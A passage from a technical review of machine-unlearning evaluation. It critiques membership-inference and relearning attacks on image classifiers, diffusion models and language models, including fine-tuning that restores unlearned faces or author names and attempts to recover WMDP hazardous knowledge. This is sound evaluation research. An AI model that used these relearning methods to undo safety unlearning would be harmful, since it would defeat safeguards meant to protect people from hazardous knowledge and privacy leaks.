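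### The attack on individual images

In the sample-wise version, the attacker starts with a pool of retained, forgotten and test images without knowing which is which. Fine-tuning on a mix of forgotten and unseen images would teach the model both, so the attacker instead fine-tunes on data they presume the model has retained.

1. Run LiRA on the whole pool.
2. Treat the 20,000 images with the highest scores as the retain set.
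3. Fine-tune the model on them for five epochs, at a tenth of the original learning rate.
4. Run LiRA again on the fine-tuned model.

This fine-tuning can lower the loss on forgotten images more than on test images, as in the same paper's loss plots, so the two are easier to tell apart in the second run of LiRA than in the first. An attacker without access to the weights can't fine-tune the model and can only use ordinary LiRA.

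The second step could also distort the result. If LiRA wrongly puts a test image among the 20,000, the model trains on it, and the image will then look even more like a member. The same happens to any forgotten image in the set, so some correct guesses may come from training on those images directly. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many test or forgotten images ended up in the presumed retain set.

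This test used a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-20, each after unlearning a random 10% of the training images. The table compares the attack's balanced accuracy with that of LiRA or MIA-UP, whichever did better.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-10: best older attack | Reminiscence | CIFAR-20: best older attack | Reminiscence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 50.6 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
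| Fine-tuning | 50.7 | 50.4 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.7 | 55.6 | 61.8 | 72.9 |
| Random relabelling | 51.5 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| Influence update | 53.6 | 58.4 | 64.8 | 72.7 |
| Fisher noise | 53.6 | 57.9 | 68.2 | 75.3 |
| SCRUB | 50.9 | 51.6 | 57.6 | 63.3 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 50.9 | 51.2 | 53.1 | 57.6 |
| SalUn | 52.4 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| SFRon | 52.7 | 52.8 | 56.8 | 61.7 |
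| RUM | 52.8 | 51.2 | 52.1 | 53.2 |

The median gain over the better of the two older attacks is 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points on CIFAR-20. On CIFAR-10, MIA-UP did better against fine-tuning and RUM. The attack passed 70% only against gradient ascent, the influence update and Fisher noise, which adds random noise to the weights.

Fisher noise, the influence update and gradient ascent had all visibly failed to forget on CIFAR-20. After Fisher noise, the model classified 88% of forgotten images correctly but only 60% of test images. An attacker who flagged every correctly classified image as forgotten would reach a balanced accuracy of 64%. The same rule gives 60% for the influence update and 57% for gradient ascent. Fine-tuning improves on this rule a good deal, but it adds most where a simple accuracy check would already have revealed the failure. Gradient ascent on CIFAR-10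 is a better example of a hidden trace, because that model was less accurate on forgotten images than on test images. The fine-tuning attack reached 55.6% there.

The smaller gains may be noise. Nearly all the true positive rates for LiRA and the Reminiscence Attack in this test are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that the attacks were scored on about 500 forgotten images. With an equal number of test images, each accuracy would have a margin of error of about three points. Comparing two attacks on the same images would be somewhat more precise, but most of the CIFAR-10 differences are below one point.

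The gains also don't always extend to the images that the attack rates most likely to have been forgotten. Against SalUn on CIFAR-10, the attack found 6.8% of forgotten images at a false positive rate of 10%, while MIA-UP found 11.4% and random guessing would find 10%.

The largest sample-wise accuracies also conflict with the paper's plotted curves. For Fisher noise on CIFAR-20, the plotted curve has an AUC of 0.65, but the table gives a balanced accuracy of 75.3%, which would normally mean an AUC of at least 0.75. The AUCs for gradient ascent and the influence update are also too low for the CIFAR-20 accuracies and fit the CIFAR-10 accuracies much better, so the plots may be mislabeled. The class-wise curves and accuracies don't have this conflict.

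### Recovering a face from an image generator

Xiao and colleagues also tried the idea on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They trained it to draw two people and then made it unlearn one of them. The attacker has four public photos of the forgotten person, none from the training data, and doesn't know the name the model learned for the face. The attacker fine-tunes the model on the four photos under an arbitrary name, such as Emily, and counts the steps until the generated face reaches a similarity of 0.70 with the real one, as measured by a face-recognition network.

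| Model | Similarity to the forgotten person after unlearning | Steps to recover the face |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.13 | 65 |
| SalUn | 0.49 | 20 |
| SFRon | 0.50 | 40 |
| Meta-unlearning | 0.37 | 45 |

Meta-unlearning is designed to stop related concepts from bringing back a forgotten one. A rival attack searched for prompts that would make the models draw the forgotten face without changing their weights. It failed on every model within 100 steps and never got the similarity above 0.18.

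The step counts suggest that unlearned generators relearn faster, but the unlearned models also had less to relearn. SalUn's model could still draw a face with a similarity of 0.49. By a rough calculation, its similarity then rose by 0.014 per step, compared with 0.009 for the retrained model and under 0.008 after meta-unlearning. By this measure, only SalUn's model learned clearly faster than the retrained one. The calculation is imperfect because the starting similarities were measured using the original name, while the attack uses a new one.

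The result for SFRon is also uncertain. According to the paper's text, SFRon's model took 10 steps and the retrained model took 70, but its table lists 40 and 65. Xiao and colleagues report no error rates for this test, so it shows how quickly fine-tuning restores a face but not how often an attacker would correctly judge whether a model had unlearned someone.

*UNO* (2025) uses a similar test for other image generators. It fine-tunes an unlearned model and a retrained one on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps, then compares how much the share of forgotten data among each model's generated images changes. Because the test measures change from each model's starting point, it would partly correct for a head start like that of SalUn's model.

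### Evidence from other attacks

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the Reminiscence Attack, but several groups have tested parts of the idea. The best support for the sample-wise version comes from an experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues, in which training on retained data alone restored performance on forgotten images in unlearned models but not in a retrained one. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) similarly describes how fine-tuning language models on harmless text tends to restore forgotten content.

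*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that existing fine-tuning attacks, which came from research on language models, did little to restore an image classifier's accuracy on a forgotten class. This result is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' findings on classes, because the existing attacks tried to make the model recognise the class again from a few examples, while the Reminiscence Attack only has to measure how fast the model fits the examples.

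The same paper introduces the Prototypical Relearning Attack, which does restore accuracy. It averages the hidden features of a few real images of the forgotten class to rebuild that class's weights in the last layer. Dehghani and colleagues ran this attack with five images per class on ten unlearning methods and on models retrained without the class. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on test images of the forgotten class after the attack. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

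| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 10.5% | 39.6% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 4.8% | 26.3% | 47.6% |
| SCRUB | 1.4% | 47.2% | 59.2% |
| Random relabelling | 41.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| SalUn | 44.4% | 41.1% | 57.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 70.9% | 88.3% | 86.2% |

On TinyImageNet, all ten methods left the class far easier to recover than retraining did, with accuracies of 37% or more. This result and the clear gap for random relabelling on all three data sets agree with the class-wise results of Xiao and colleagues. The main disagreement is over fine-tuning as an unlearning method. The Reminiscence Attack was about 86% accurate against it on CIFAR-100, while the prototype attack, using five images, restored less of the class than it did in a retrained model. One possible reason is that the Reminiscence Attack updates every layer and the prototype attack updates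 only the last. If fine-tuning leaves its trace in the earlier layers, only the Reminiscence Attack would detect it.

Comparison with a retrained model is needed here too, since the retrained model reached almost 40% on CIFAR-100. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) makes the same point with new classifiers trained on a model's features, which could identify a forgotten dog even from a retrained model's features. To account for this, Dehghani and colleagues combine recovery of the forgotten class and preservation of the other classes into a single score, then subtract the score of a model retrained without that class. The Reminiscence Attack has a similar safeguard, since it compares forgotten classes with unseen ones and performs at chance on retrained models.

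*Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* (Sui, Hu and colleagues) lacks such a control. Its attack uses an unlearned model to label a set of images, trains a second model on those labels, and keeps the labels on which both models confidently agree. On a CIFAR-10 model unlearned with SalUn, the attack raised accuracy on forgotten images from 11.7% to 61.5%. But the forget set held only half the images of five classes. A retrained model could learn those classes from the other half, so it would probably label most of the forgotten images correctly too. SalUn had also cut accuracy on test images from 83.3% to 48.6%, and the attack brought it back up to 69.7%, so much of the recovery on forgotten images may come from repairing general damage to the model.

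Some tests of whether a model once knew a class need no fine-tuning. *Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2023) trained a classifier to separate a model's losses on an unlearned class from those on a held-out class, before Xiao and colleagues presented themselves as the first to formalise the problem. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) uses the model's wrong answers instead. A model never trained on cars tends to classify them as trucks, and an unlearned model may do so less often, so the attack measures the probability of the class most similar to the forgotten one. Xiao and colleagues compared their attack only with LiRA and MIA-UP, which were built for single images, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning adds to an output-based attack designed for classes.

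## When is held-out data a fair comparison for forgotten data?

Membership tests, loss plots and fine-tuning attacks all compare forgotten data with held-out data, which the model never saw. A difference between the two is evidence of memory only if it would not also appear in a model that had never trained on the forgotten data. This depends largely on how the forget set itself differs from the held-out data.

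### Random forget sets

If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it should treat it like any other unseen data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* gives a bound for this case. For a retrained model and a random forget set $F$,

$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_T-\text{Acc}_F|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2|F|\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of forgotten examples, $\text{Acc}_F$ is the accuracy on them and $\text{Acc}_T$ is the expected accuracy on new data from the same distribution. The proof treats the forgotten examples as independent draws that the model gets right or wrong. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value.

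| Size of the forget set | Gap of 2 points or more | 5 points or more | 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no limit | no limit | at most 27% |
| 1,000 | at most 90% | at most 1.3% | almost never |
| 5,000 | at most 3.7% | almost never | almost never |

A random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images, so the four-point gap that gradient ascent left between forgotten and test images in Xiao and colleagues' experiments is very unlikely to be chance. For 100 images the bound is nearly useless, partly because it has to hold at every level of accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of only 3 points on 100 images, so a 10-point gap would occur by chance much less often than the 27% the bound allows. The bound also leaves out the test set's sampling error.

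According to the paper, the same reasoning applies to the loss. It needs a small change, because Hoeffding's inequality requires an upper limit and the logarithmic loss has none. If we cap the loss at 10, the exponent becomes $-2|F|\varepsilon^2/100$, and with 5,000 examples the chance of a gap of 0.2 or more in average loss is at most 3.7%.

A randomly chosen forget set and an equally large held-out sample from the same source are interchangeable for a model retrained without the forget set. Any quantity we compute the same way on both therefore has the same distribution. This includes sharpness, along with slope, curvature and the number of steps needed to relearn the data.

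The absence of a gap can also mislead. *Ascent Fails to Forget* compares the predictions of 100 original models with those of 100 retrained ones, using a distance that is zero when the two groups behave identically. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits with many near-duplicates, the distance was 1.79 on a forget set containing a tenth of the data and 1.71 on validation data. Even before any unlearning, the original models' predictions on the forget set were similar to those of retrained models. Any unlearning method would appear to succeed on such data, so evaluators should first check that the original model shows a gap.

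### Forget sets that were different from the start

Deletion requests are rarely random samples of the training data. Someone may ask for the removal of their own photos, or a developer may remove a class or a batch of mislabelled images. Yet *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that nearly all unlearning methods have been tested on random samples. If a forget set holds unusually hard examples, a model retrained without them might score 60% on that set and 90% on test data, and none of the 30-point gap would come from memory because the model never saw either set.

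Now suppose an unlearned model scores 70% on the same forget set and 90% on test data. Compared with the test data, it seems to have forgotten too much. Compared with the retrained model, it still does 10 points too well on the forgotten examples. The control is to measure the gap on both models and subtract:

$$\text{excess gap}=\big[M_u(F)-M_u(H)\big]-\big[M_r(F)-M_r(H)\big].$$

Here $M$ is the measure, $H$ is the held-out data, and $u$ and $r$ stand for the unlearned and retrained models. In the example, the excess is (70 − 90) − (60 − 90) = 10 points.

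Subtraction is less suitable for sharpness, because rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its predictions. Comparing the ratio of forget-set to held-out sharpness in the unlearned and retrained models avoids part of this problem. Using several retrained models for the comparison is better than using one, because the ratio will also vary between retraining runs.

For a forgotten class, the held-out data should be other classes that the model never saw, but even these may be easier or harder to learn than the forgotten one.

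Held-out data from another source cause a similar problem. If the forgotten photos came from phones and the held-out ones from a studio, an attacker could separate them by image quality without using the model at all. Testing the attack on a retrained model would reveal the mismatch, but subtracting the attack's score on that model wouldn't fully correct for it. An attack that is already 95% accurate on the retrained model can gain at most five percentage points on the unlearned one, however much information about the forgotten photos the unlearned model retains.

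*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) deals with unequal forgotten and held-out sets by swapping them. It points out that a membership attack's raw accuracy is poorly calibrated, and that a retrained model won't necessarily get the lowest score. Its SWAP test trains a model on the retain set plus set A, unlearns A and uses set B as held-out data, then repeats the whole procedure with A and B exchanged.

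Suppose a biased attack labels 70% of A but only 40% of B as "forgotten", even on a retrained model. Its advantage is +30 points when A is the forget set and B is held out. After A and B swap roles, retraining still uses only the retain set, so the attack assigns the same labels and its advantage is −30 points. The average is zero. If the advantages on an unlearned model were +40 and −20, the average would be 10 points, which the bias could not explain.

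Tu and colleagues prove that averaging over all possible splits gives a retrained model an advantage of exactly zero against any attack. But the evaluator has to train the original model at least twice, so an outside auditor with a single finished model can't run the test.

### Which retrained model is the right one?

"Retrained without the forgotten data" can mean two things. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, from "unlearning", which removes everything the model learned about the concept those examples represent. The right comparison depends on which one the developer wants.

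Take a face-recognition model that trained on 30 photos of one person, and a forget set with five of them.

| Purpose | Retrain without | Suitable held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the five photos ("untraining") | Those five photos | New photos of the same person |
| Stop the model recognising the person ("unlearning") | All 30 photos | Photos of people who were never in the training data |

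After perfect untraining, the model should still recognise the person in the five deleted photos, because it learned the face from the other 25. For the same reason, the loss on those photos might be low or fall quickly during fine-tuning. If we compared them with photos of strangers, we would find a gap and wrongly attribute it to the deleted photos.

The opposite mistake is to use membership inference to test whether a concept is gone. As Triantafillou and colleagues note, an attack may fail to identify any example in the forget set while the model retains the concept from similar examples. If the model never memorised the forgotten examples, the correct way to untrain may be to leave the model unchanged, whereas removing the concept would require a large change.

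The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the concept, as in Xiao and colleagues' class-wise experiments, where the model unlearned all the training images of a class. Their sample-wise experiments test untraining, so ordinary test images are the right comparison there.

### Forgetting too much

Forgetting too much can expose the forgotten data just as forgetting too little does, because an unusually high loss also stands out. Many evaluations nevertheless treat a lower membership score as better.

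*MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, calls the two failures under-unlearning and over-unlearning. Its privacy score compares the AUC of the same attack on the unlearned and retrained models:

$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_u-\text{AUC}_r}{\text{AUC}_r}.$$

Under MUSE's sign convention, a high AUC means that forgotten text looks less familiar than held-out text. If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.2 scores −60% and one with 0.8 scores +60%. The second model has forgotten too much, but both are equally exposed because an attacker can reverse the guesses. *DUSK* (2025), a later benchmark for language models, normalises its scores in the same way.

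An experiment in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* showed both failures, one after the other. The language model PaLM 2 had memorised 100 random strings during fine-tuning, and the researchers tried to make it forget them by training it further on the other fine-tuning data. Membership inference was least accurate after two epochs, improved from the third, and by the tenth was as accurate as before unlearning.

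Stopping at the right moment is hard because examples reach it at different times. The same researchers tried dropping each string from the unlearning run once the model gave it a lower probability than the average from models that had never seen it. They ended the run after dropping more than half of the strings, but the attack was still over 75% accurate. Many dropped strings kept getting less probable, probably because the model was learning to assign a high loss to any random string.

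Choosing the best run afterwards can hide this difficulty. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, a few gradient-ascent runs on just 10 random images came close to retrained models without damaging the rest of the model. Someone who tried enough learning rates and stopping times could present such a run as a success, but they would need the retrained models to know which run to pick.

### Comparing an example with itself

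Average scores can also cancel out opposite errors. Consider two images, with invented values for the model's confidence on the logit scale.

| | Models that never saw the image | Models that unlearned it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy image | 5 | 3 |
| Hard image | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

Unlearning has gone too far on the easy image and not far enough on the hard one. The two columns have the same average, and the AUC is exactly 0.5 because a randomly chosen value from the right-hand column is higher than one from the left-hand column half the time. An attacker who knows what to expect for each image does far better, because with a standard deviation of 0.5, each image's two values are four standard deviations apart.

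U-LiRA, the attack introduced in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, uses each image as its own held-out data. It compares models that unlearned the image with models that never trained on it, so there is no need to find a different image of equal difficulty.

The main test used CIFAR-10:

1. The researchers trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of the training images.
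2. They ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per model, for a total of 10,240 unlearned models. Each forget set held 200 images of the same class.
3. Half of the unlearned models served as shadow models. For every image of that class, the attack used 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.
4. The other half served as targets, with non-members from the same class as the forgotten images.

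The baseline was a single classifier that applied the same rule to every image. It had an unfair advantage because it learned from labelled outputs of the model under attack. Both the baseline and U-LiRA were more than 78% accurate before unlearning. After unlearning with SCRUB or sparse fine-tuning, the baseline fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's margin over random guessing was two to three times the baseline's. For example, if the baseline had scored 54%, U-LiRA would have scored between 58% and 62%.

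These models were badly overfitted, trained without data augmentation and only 73% accurate on test data, so the absolute attack scores are probably higher than for a carefully trained classifier. The ratio between the two attacks' scores is more informative. The baseline also ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so an attack that needs little compute may be good enough for choosing between methods, even though it understates the leakage from each.

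The shadow models that had never trained on an image had still unlearned other images. If they hadn't, an attack might mistake the general damage from unlearning for memory of the image. RULI, the attack in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, measures privacy by comparing forgotten examples with held-out ones after unlearning. It measures how well unlearning worked separately, by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one.

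RULI also tests especially vulnerable examples, since a random forget set may contain few of them. The average score on a random forget set can therefore be low even when the few examples that the model memorised most are at high risk.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) deliberately avoids seeking out the most vulnerable examples for its evaluation, arguing that a realistic attacker neither knows nor controls what is in the forget set. It also considers the possibility that an example is still in the retain set, which most tests leave out. An attacker who starts with an unknown photo has to distinguish between retained, forgotten and never-seen data, which is harder than telling forgotten data from never-seen data.

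The main obstacle to per-example tests is the amount of computation they require. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues calculate that an earlier version of LiRA for unlearning took more than 2.5 million unlearning runs per method. They recommend an "offline" version that needs only one run, though it is a weaker attack. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses four reference models trained on the retain set, and divides the target model's probability for the correct label by their average. This corrects for an image's difficulty, but four models give only a rough estimate of how widely its score normally varies. Grimes and colleagues also found that methods which withstood a simple loss-based attack did not necessarily withstand stronger ones.

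### The format of the fine-tuning data

Tests based on fine-tuning have another complication, which is that the result depends on what the model trains on. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* examines cases in which harmless training data bring back forgotten text. The researchers made a language model forget 10 of the 200 fictitious authors in TOFU, then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions and answers:

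- The "topical" set asked about the same authors but not for their names. A typical question was where a particular author was born.
- The "syntactic" set asked for the full names of other authors, in the same wording as the test questions.

Similarity here is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, scaled so that 1 means identical. The syntactic set averaged 0.45 similarity to the test questions, and the topical set averaged 0.23.

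The syntactic set restored more of the forgotten names than the topical set with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the syntactic set restored names after a few updates, while the topical set restored none. This is surprising because only the topical set contained the authors' names. The model must have retained the names that the syntactic set restored from its original training.

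Syntax may be too narrow an explanation, though, because the questions in that set also asked for the same kind of information as the test. The model may have relearned the task of naming an author as well as the wording. Either way, failing to recover forgotten data may only mean that the fine-tuning data had the wrong format.

A falling loss can also wrongly suggest that the model is recovering a forgotten name. The researchers found that unlearning suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more than the names. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens of stock phrasing with an average loss of 4, and 5 tokens of name with an average loss of 6, for an overall average of 4.4. If fine-tuning restores only the phrasing and lowers its loss to 0.5, the overall average falls to 1.6, although the model is no closer to producing the name. Held-out questions in the same format would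 show much of the same fall. If the held-out questions used another format, the fall could be mistaken for memory of the name.

The number of training steps also matters. In an earlier benchmark, fine-tuning data on a closely related topic appeared to restore the most, but training lasted one epoch on each set, so larger sets got more updates. When the researchers gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

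### Controls for a sharpness-based test

A test that uses sharpness to detect forgotten data needs at least these controls:

- Match forgotten and held-out examples by loss, because curvature depends on the model's confidence. This can undo other matching. If unlearning has raised the loss on ordinary images, their partners will be unusually difficult held-out images, so the same pairs also need to be measured on a retrained model.
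- Draw the held-out data from the same distribution as the forget set, including its classes, source and format. Use equally large samples and the same number of fine-tuning steps for both.
- Repeat the measurement on several models retrained without the forget set, and on the original model. The original should show a gap, or the test can't detect memory in the first place.
- Calibrate each example against its own sharpness in models that never trained on it. Some of those models should have unlearned other data, to account for general damage.
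- Report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or below. This takes a lot of held-out data, since even 10,000 examples produce only about 10 false positives at that rate.

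## Why can forgotten text look flatter than unseen text in language models?

In image classifiers, the loss on forgotten images can fall steeply when the weights change slightly. *REMIND* reports what looks like the opposite in language models. Replacing words changed an unlearned model's loss less on forgotten text than on unseen text.

The two results don't directly contradict each other, because one experiment changes the weights and the other changes the input. But it is unclear whether the flatness is left over from training on the text, is a side effect of unlearning, or comes from a difference between the kinds of text compared.

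### How REMIND measures flatness in text

The method needs only a model's losses, not its weights.

1. Go through the tokens of a text and give each a 30% chance of being swapped for one of its 20 nearest neighbours, according to the embeddings of GPT-2, an older language model.
2. Repeat this to get 15 altered versions of the text.
3. Record the unlearned model's loss on the original and on each version.
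4. Summarise the losses in 14 features.
5. Give the features to a classifier that has learned from labelled examples to sort texts into retained, forgotten and held-out.

Each version of a 300-token text has about 90 tokens replaced, so "flat" describes a wide region around the text, not the curvature at a single point.

Four of the features measure the level of the loss: the loss on the original text and the mean, highest and lowest loss among its altered versions. Most of the others measure how much the loss varies, and three use a separate text encoder to estimate its slope. Several features overlap. For example, subtracting the original's loss from each altered version's loss doesn't change the variance, so the variance of these differences duplicates that of the losses themselves.

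In the researchers' histograms, forgotten texts had low variance, gentle slopes and small differences from their altered versions, even though their losses overlapped with those of other texts. Retained texts were in what the paper calls "sharp, well-fitted basins". These histograms are the main evidence that forgotten text is flatter. The classifier's scores can't confirm this, because the classifier also uses the loss value and would score just as well if forgotten text were sharper.

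### What is behind the average score?

The random-forest version of the classifier separated forgotten texts from the other two groups with an average AUC of 80.6 out of 100, which fell to 71.6 on paraphrased texts. The best older method, which adjusts the loss for how well a text compresses, averaged 64.3 on the original texts.

This comparison favours REMIND, which could learn from up to 1,000 labelled examples per benchmark, while the older methods appear to use a single threshold. Suppose retained texts have a loss of 1, forgotten texts 2 and held-out texts 3. A threshold on the loss has an AUC of 50 for forgotten texts, because their loss is higher than that of the retained half of the other texts and lower than that of the held-out half. A classifier that can learn two thresholds identifies all the forgotten texts. A classifier trained on the loss alone would have been a fairer baseline.

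The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. The table gives the tree-based classifier's AUC for distinguishing each group of texts from the other two.

| Benchmark | Forgotten | Held-out | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (six unlearned models) | 84.7 to 99.9 | 95.4 to 100 | 82.7 to 99.7 |
| MUSE-News | 82.8 | 97.2 | 88.7 |
| TOFU-forget10 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 72.0 |
| MUSE-Books | 56.5 | 56.1 | 53.5 |
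| TOFU-forget05 | 54.3 | 51.7 | 53.8 |

For forgotten texts, the six WMDP models averaged 91.5 and the other four averaged 67.2. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, did slightly better on the two hardest benchmarks, with 59.4 on MUSE-Books and 57.5 on TOFU-forget05.

WMDP tests whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge, for example about biological weapons. It has no held-out set, so the researchers used its multiple-choice test questions instead. The texts to be unlearned are ordinary prose and code. A classifier with labelled examples of both could learn to recognise the questions by their typical losses, regardless of what the model remembers. This would explain why the classifier identified the held-out texts almost perfectly.

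TOFU's texts are all questions and answers about fictitious authors, so its three groups should be more alike. The accuracies for TOFU-forget05 are consistent with a test set of 240 texts, 80 from each group. With so few texts, an AUC within about 8 points of 50 could be due to chance, and both classifiers' AUCs are in that range. The MUSE-Books test set was about twice as large, and its scores are slightly better than chance.

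Mismatched texts don't obviously explain all the results. MUSE-News comes with its own held-out articles, and the classifier still recognised them easily. In TOFU-forget10, where the model had to forget twice as many authors as in TOFU-forget05, the score for forgotten texts rose to 75.3, even though held-out texts remained hard to recognise. This rise is the best sign in the data that forgotten text can have distinguishing features of its own.

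*REMIND* reports no scores for retrained models or for the models before unlearning, so it is unclear how much of each score comes from the texts themselves. A retrained control for TOFU would take fairly little compute, since it requires only fine-tuning. The paper's detailed results include a column comparing forgotten with held-out text, the most relevant comparison for membership inference, but its values are identical to the accuracy column in every row, probably by mistake.

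*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such scores can be. The paper compares forget-set and retain-set texts using a common membership test based on the probabilities of a text's least likely tokens. The test's AUC was 70.8 before unlearning, when both sets still counted as training data, so it must have been picking up some other difference between them. The AUC fell to 26.1 after 100 rounds of aggressive gradient ascent. Fine-tuning on the forgotten texts then raised it to 74.5, above where it started, although the model's accuracy on those texts had recovered only from 0% to 2.1%.

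### Training flattens the loss around images

Research on image classifiers gives one reason to expect the loss to be flat around data a model once trained on. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy tracked input curvature while training ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023). To estimate curvature, they changed every pixel by 0.001 in a random direction, measured how much the gradient changed, and averaged over ten such changes.

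The curvature around training images rose at first, then fell once the model began to overfit, while the curvature around validation images kept rising. Once the model classifies a training image correctly, further training mainly makes it more confident, which lowers the curvature around that image. The model isn't trained on validation images, so the curvature around them doesn't fall in this way.

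Training images tend to have lower curvature than unseen images, but among training images, memorised ones tend to have higher curvature than the rest. The 5,000 most memorised CIFAR-100 images had higher average curvature than the training set as a whole at every stage. When Garg and colleagues gave 1% of CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, ranking the images by curvature identified the mislabelled ones with an AUC of 97.4. Training on an unusual image can therefore lower its curvature but still leave it higher than that of an ordinary training image.

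Ravikumar and colleagues proved an upper bound on the memorisation score that increases linearly with input curvature. The bound also includes a constant that grows with the number of training examples $m$, part of which is $(4m-1)\gamma/L$, where $\gamma$ is the gap between training and expected loss and $L$ is the largest possible loss. With 50,000 images, this part alone exceeds 1 unless $\gamma$ is below about five millionths of $L$. Memorisation scores can't exceed 1, so we can learn little about real networks from the bound. The empirical evidence is better. Across 1,000 CIFAR-100 models, memorisation and curvature had a roughly linear relation, although the plot used the highest curvature at each level of memorisation, not the average.

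*Curvature Clues*, by Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy, uses the difference in loss curvature between training and test images for a membership attack. Like LiRA, the attack uses shadow models to learn what to expect for each image, but it compares curvatures instead of confidences. It estimates curvature from the loss at slightly altered versions of the image, so the attacker doesn't need the target model's weights.

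| AUC | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, best version | 77.5 | 93.5 | 68.8 |
| Curvature, likelihood ratio | 72.3 | 90.2 | 58.9 |
| LiRA | 73.5 | 88.9 | 61.7 |
| Best other attack | 76.5 | 90.9 | 67.3 |

Input curvature carries information about membership in the training set, but its advantage is small. When used in a likelihood-ratio test like LiRA's, it beat LiRA only on CIFAR-100. These experiments also used ordinary trained models, so they don't show how unlearning affects the curvature around an image.

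### Is the flatness leftover memory?

In the *REMIND* histograms, retained text is sharp. This is strong evidence against incomplete unlearning as the main reason forgotten text is flat, unless the retained texts were of a different kind. If training flattens the loss around an example and unlearning only partly undoes this, retained text should be at least as flat as forgotten text, since the model trained on both and never had to forget the retained text.

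The sharpness of retained text is easier to explain. The image classifiers trained for hundreds of epochs, until they predicted every training label with near certainty. A language model usually trains on a text far fewer times and still predicts many of its words with low confidence. Replacing 30% of the tokens is also a much larger change than moving each pixel by 0.001. When a model has memorised a passage, this removes context it relies on, and the loss can jump. Memorised text can therefore look sharp under large changes even if it is flat under tiny ones.

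Unlearning itself could produce the flatness. RMU, for example, pushes the model's internal representations of forgotten text towards random targets. If every version of a forgotten passage ends up with similarly meaningless representations, changing the exact words has little effect on the loss.

Forgotten text may look flatter because unlearning can leave a model close to guessing, and a model that is guessing does about as badly on any version of the text. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found that RMU multiplied the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's forget texts by roughly 10,000, which adds about 9.2 to the average loss per token. If the loss was originally 2.5, it would now be 11.7, almost the same as the loss from guessing evenly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens.

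This can't be the whole explanation, because the losses of forgotten and other texts overlapped in the histograms. It also fits some methods better than others. NPO multiplied perplexity by about $10^{31}$, adding about 71 to the loss per token. The model then assigns high probability to wrong tokens, and its loss could still change a lot from one version to the next.

A more direct test would run the same unlearning procedure on texts the model had never trained on. If those texts became equally flat, the flatness would come from the procedure. If only texts from the training data became flat, leftover memory would be a more likely explanation. An attacker could use either kind of trace to find out which texts someone asked to remove. The difference matters to a developer, though, because flatness that comes from the procedure doesn't mean the model still holds the information.

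### Sharpness in the weights of language models

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, studied how the loss depends on the weights instead. They used NPO to remove WMDP's biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and plotted the loss on the forget set along two random directions in weight space. The unlearned model had a high loss, as intended, but the loss surface around it was sharp, meaning that small changes to the weights changed the loss quickly.

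They then adapted SAM to make unlearning more robust. The new objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell_f(w+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(w).$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the unlearning objective, which is low when the model has forgotten, $\ell_r$ is the loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The inner maximum is reached at the change $\delta$ that best undoes the forgetting, which simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model. For small $\rho$, this is close to minimising $\ell_f+\rho\|\nabla\ell_f\|$ together with the retain-set loss, where the gradient term penalises a steep slope in $\ell_f$. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.01. They found that 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 interfered with unlearning.

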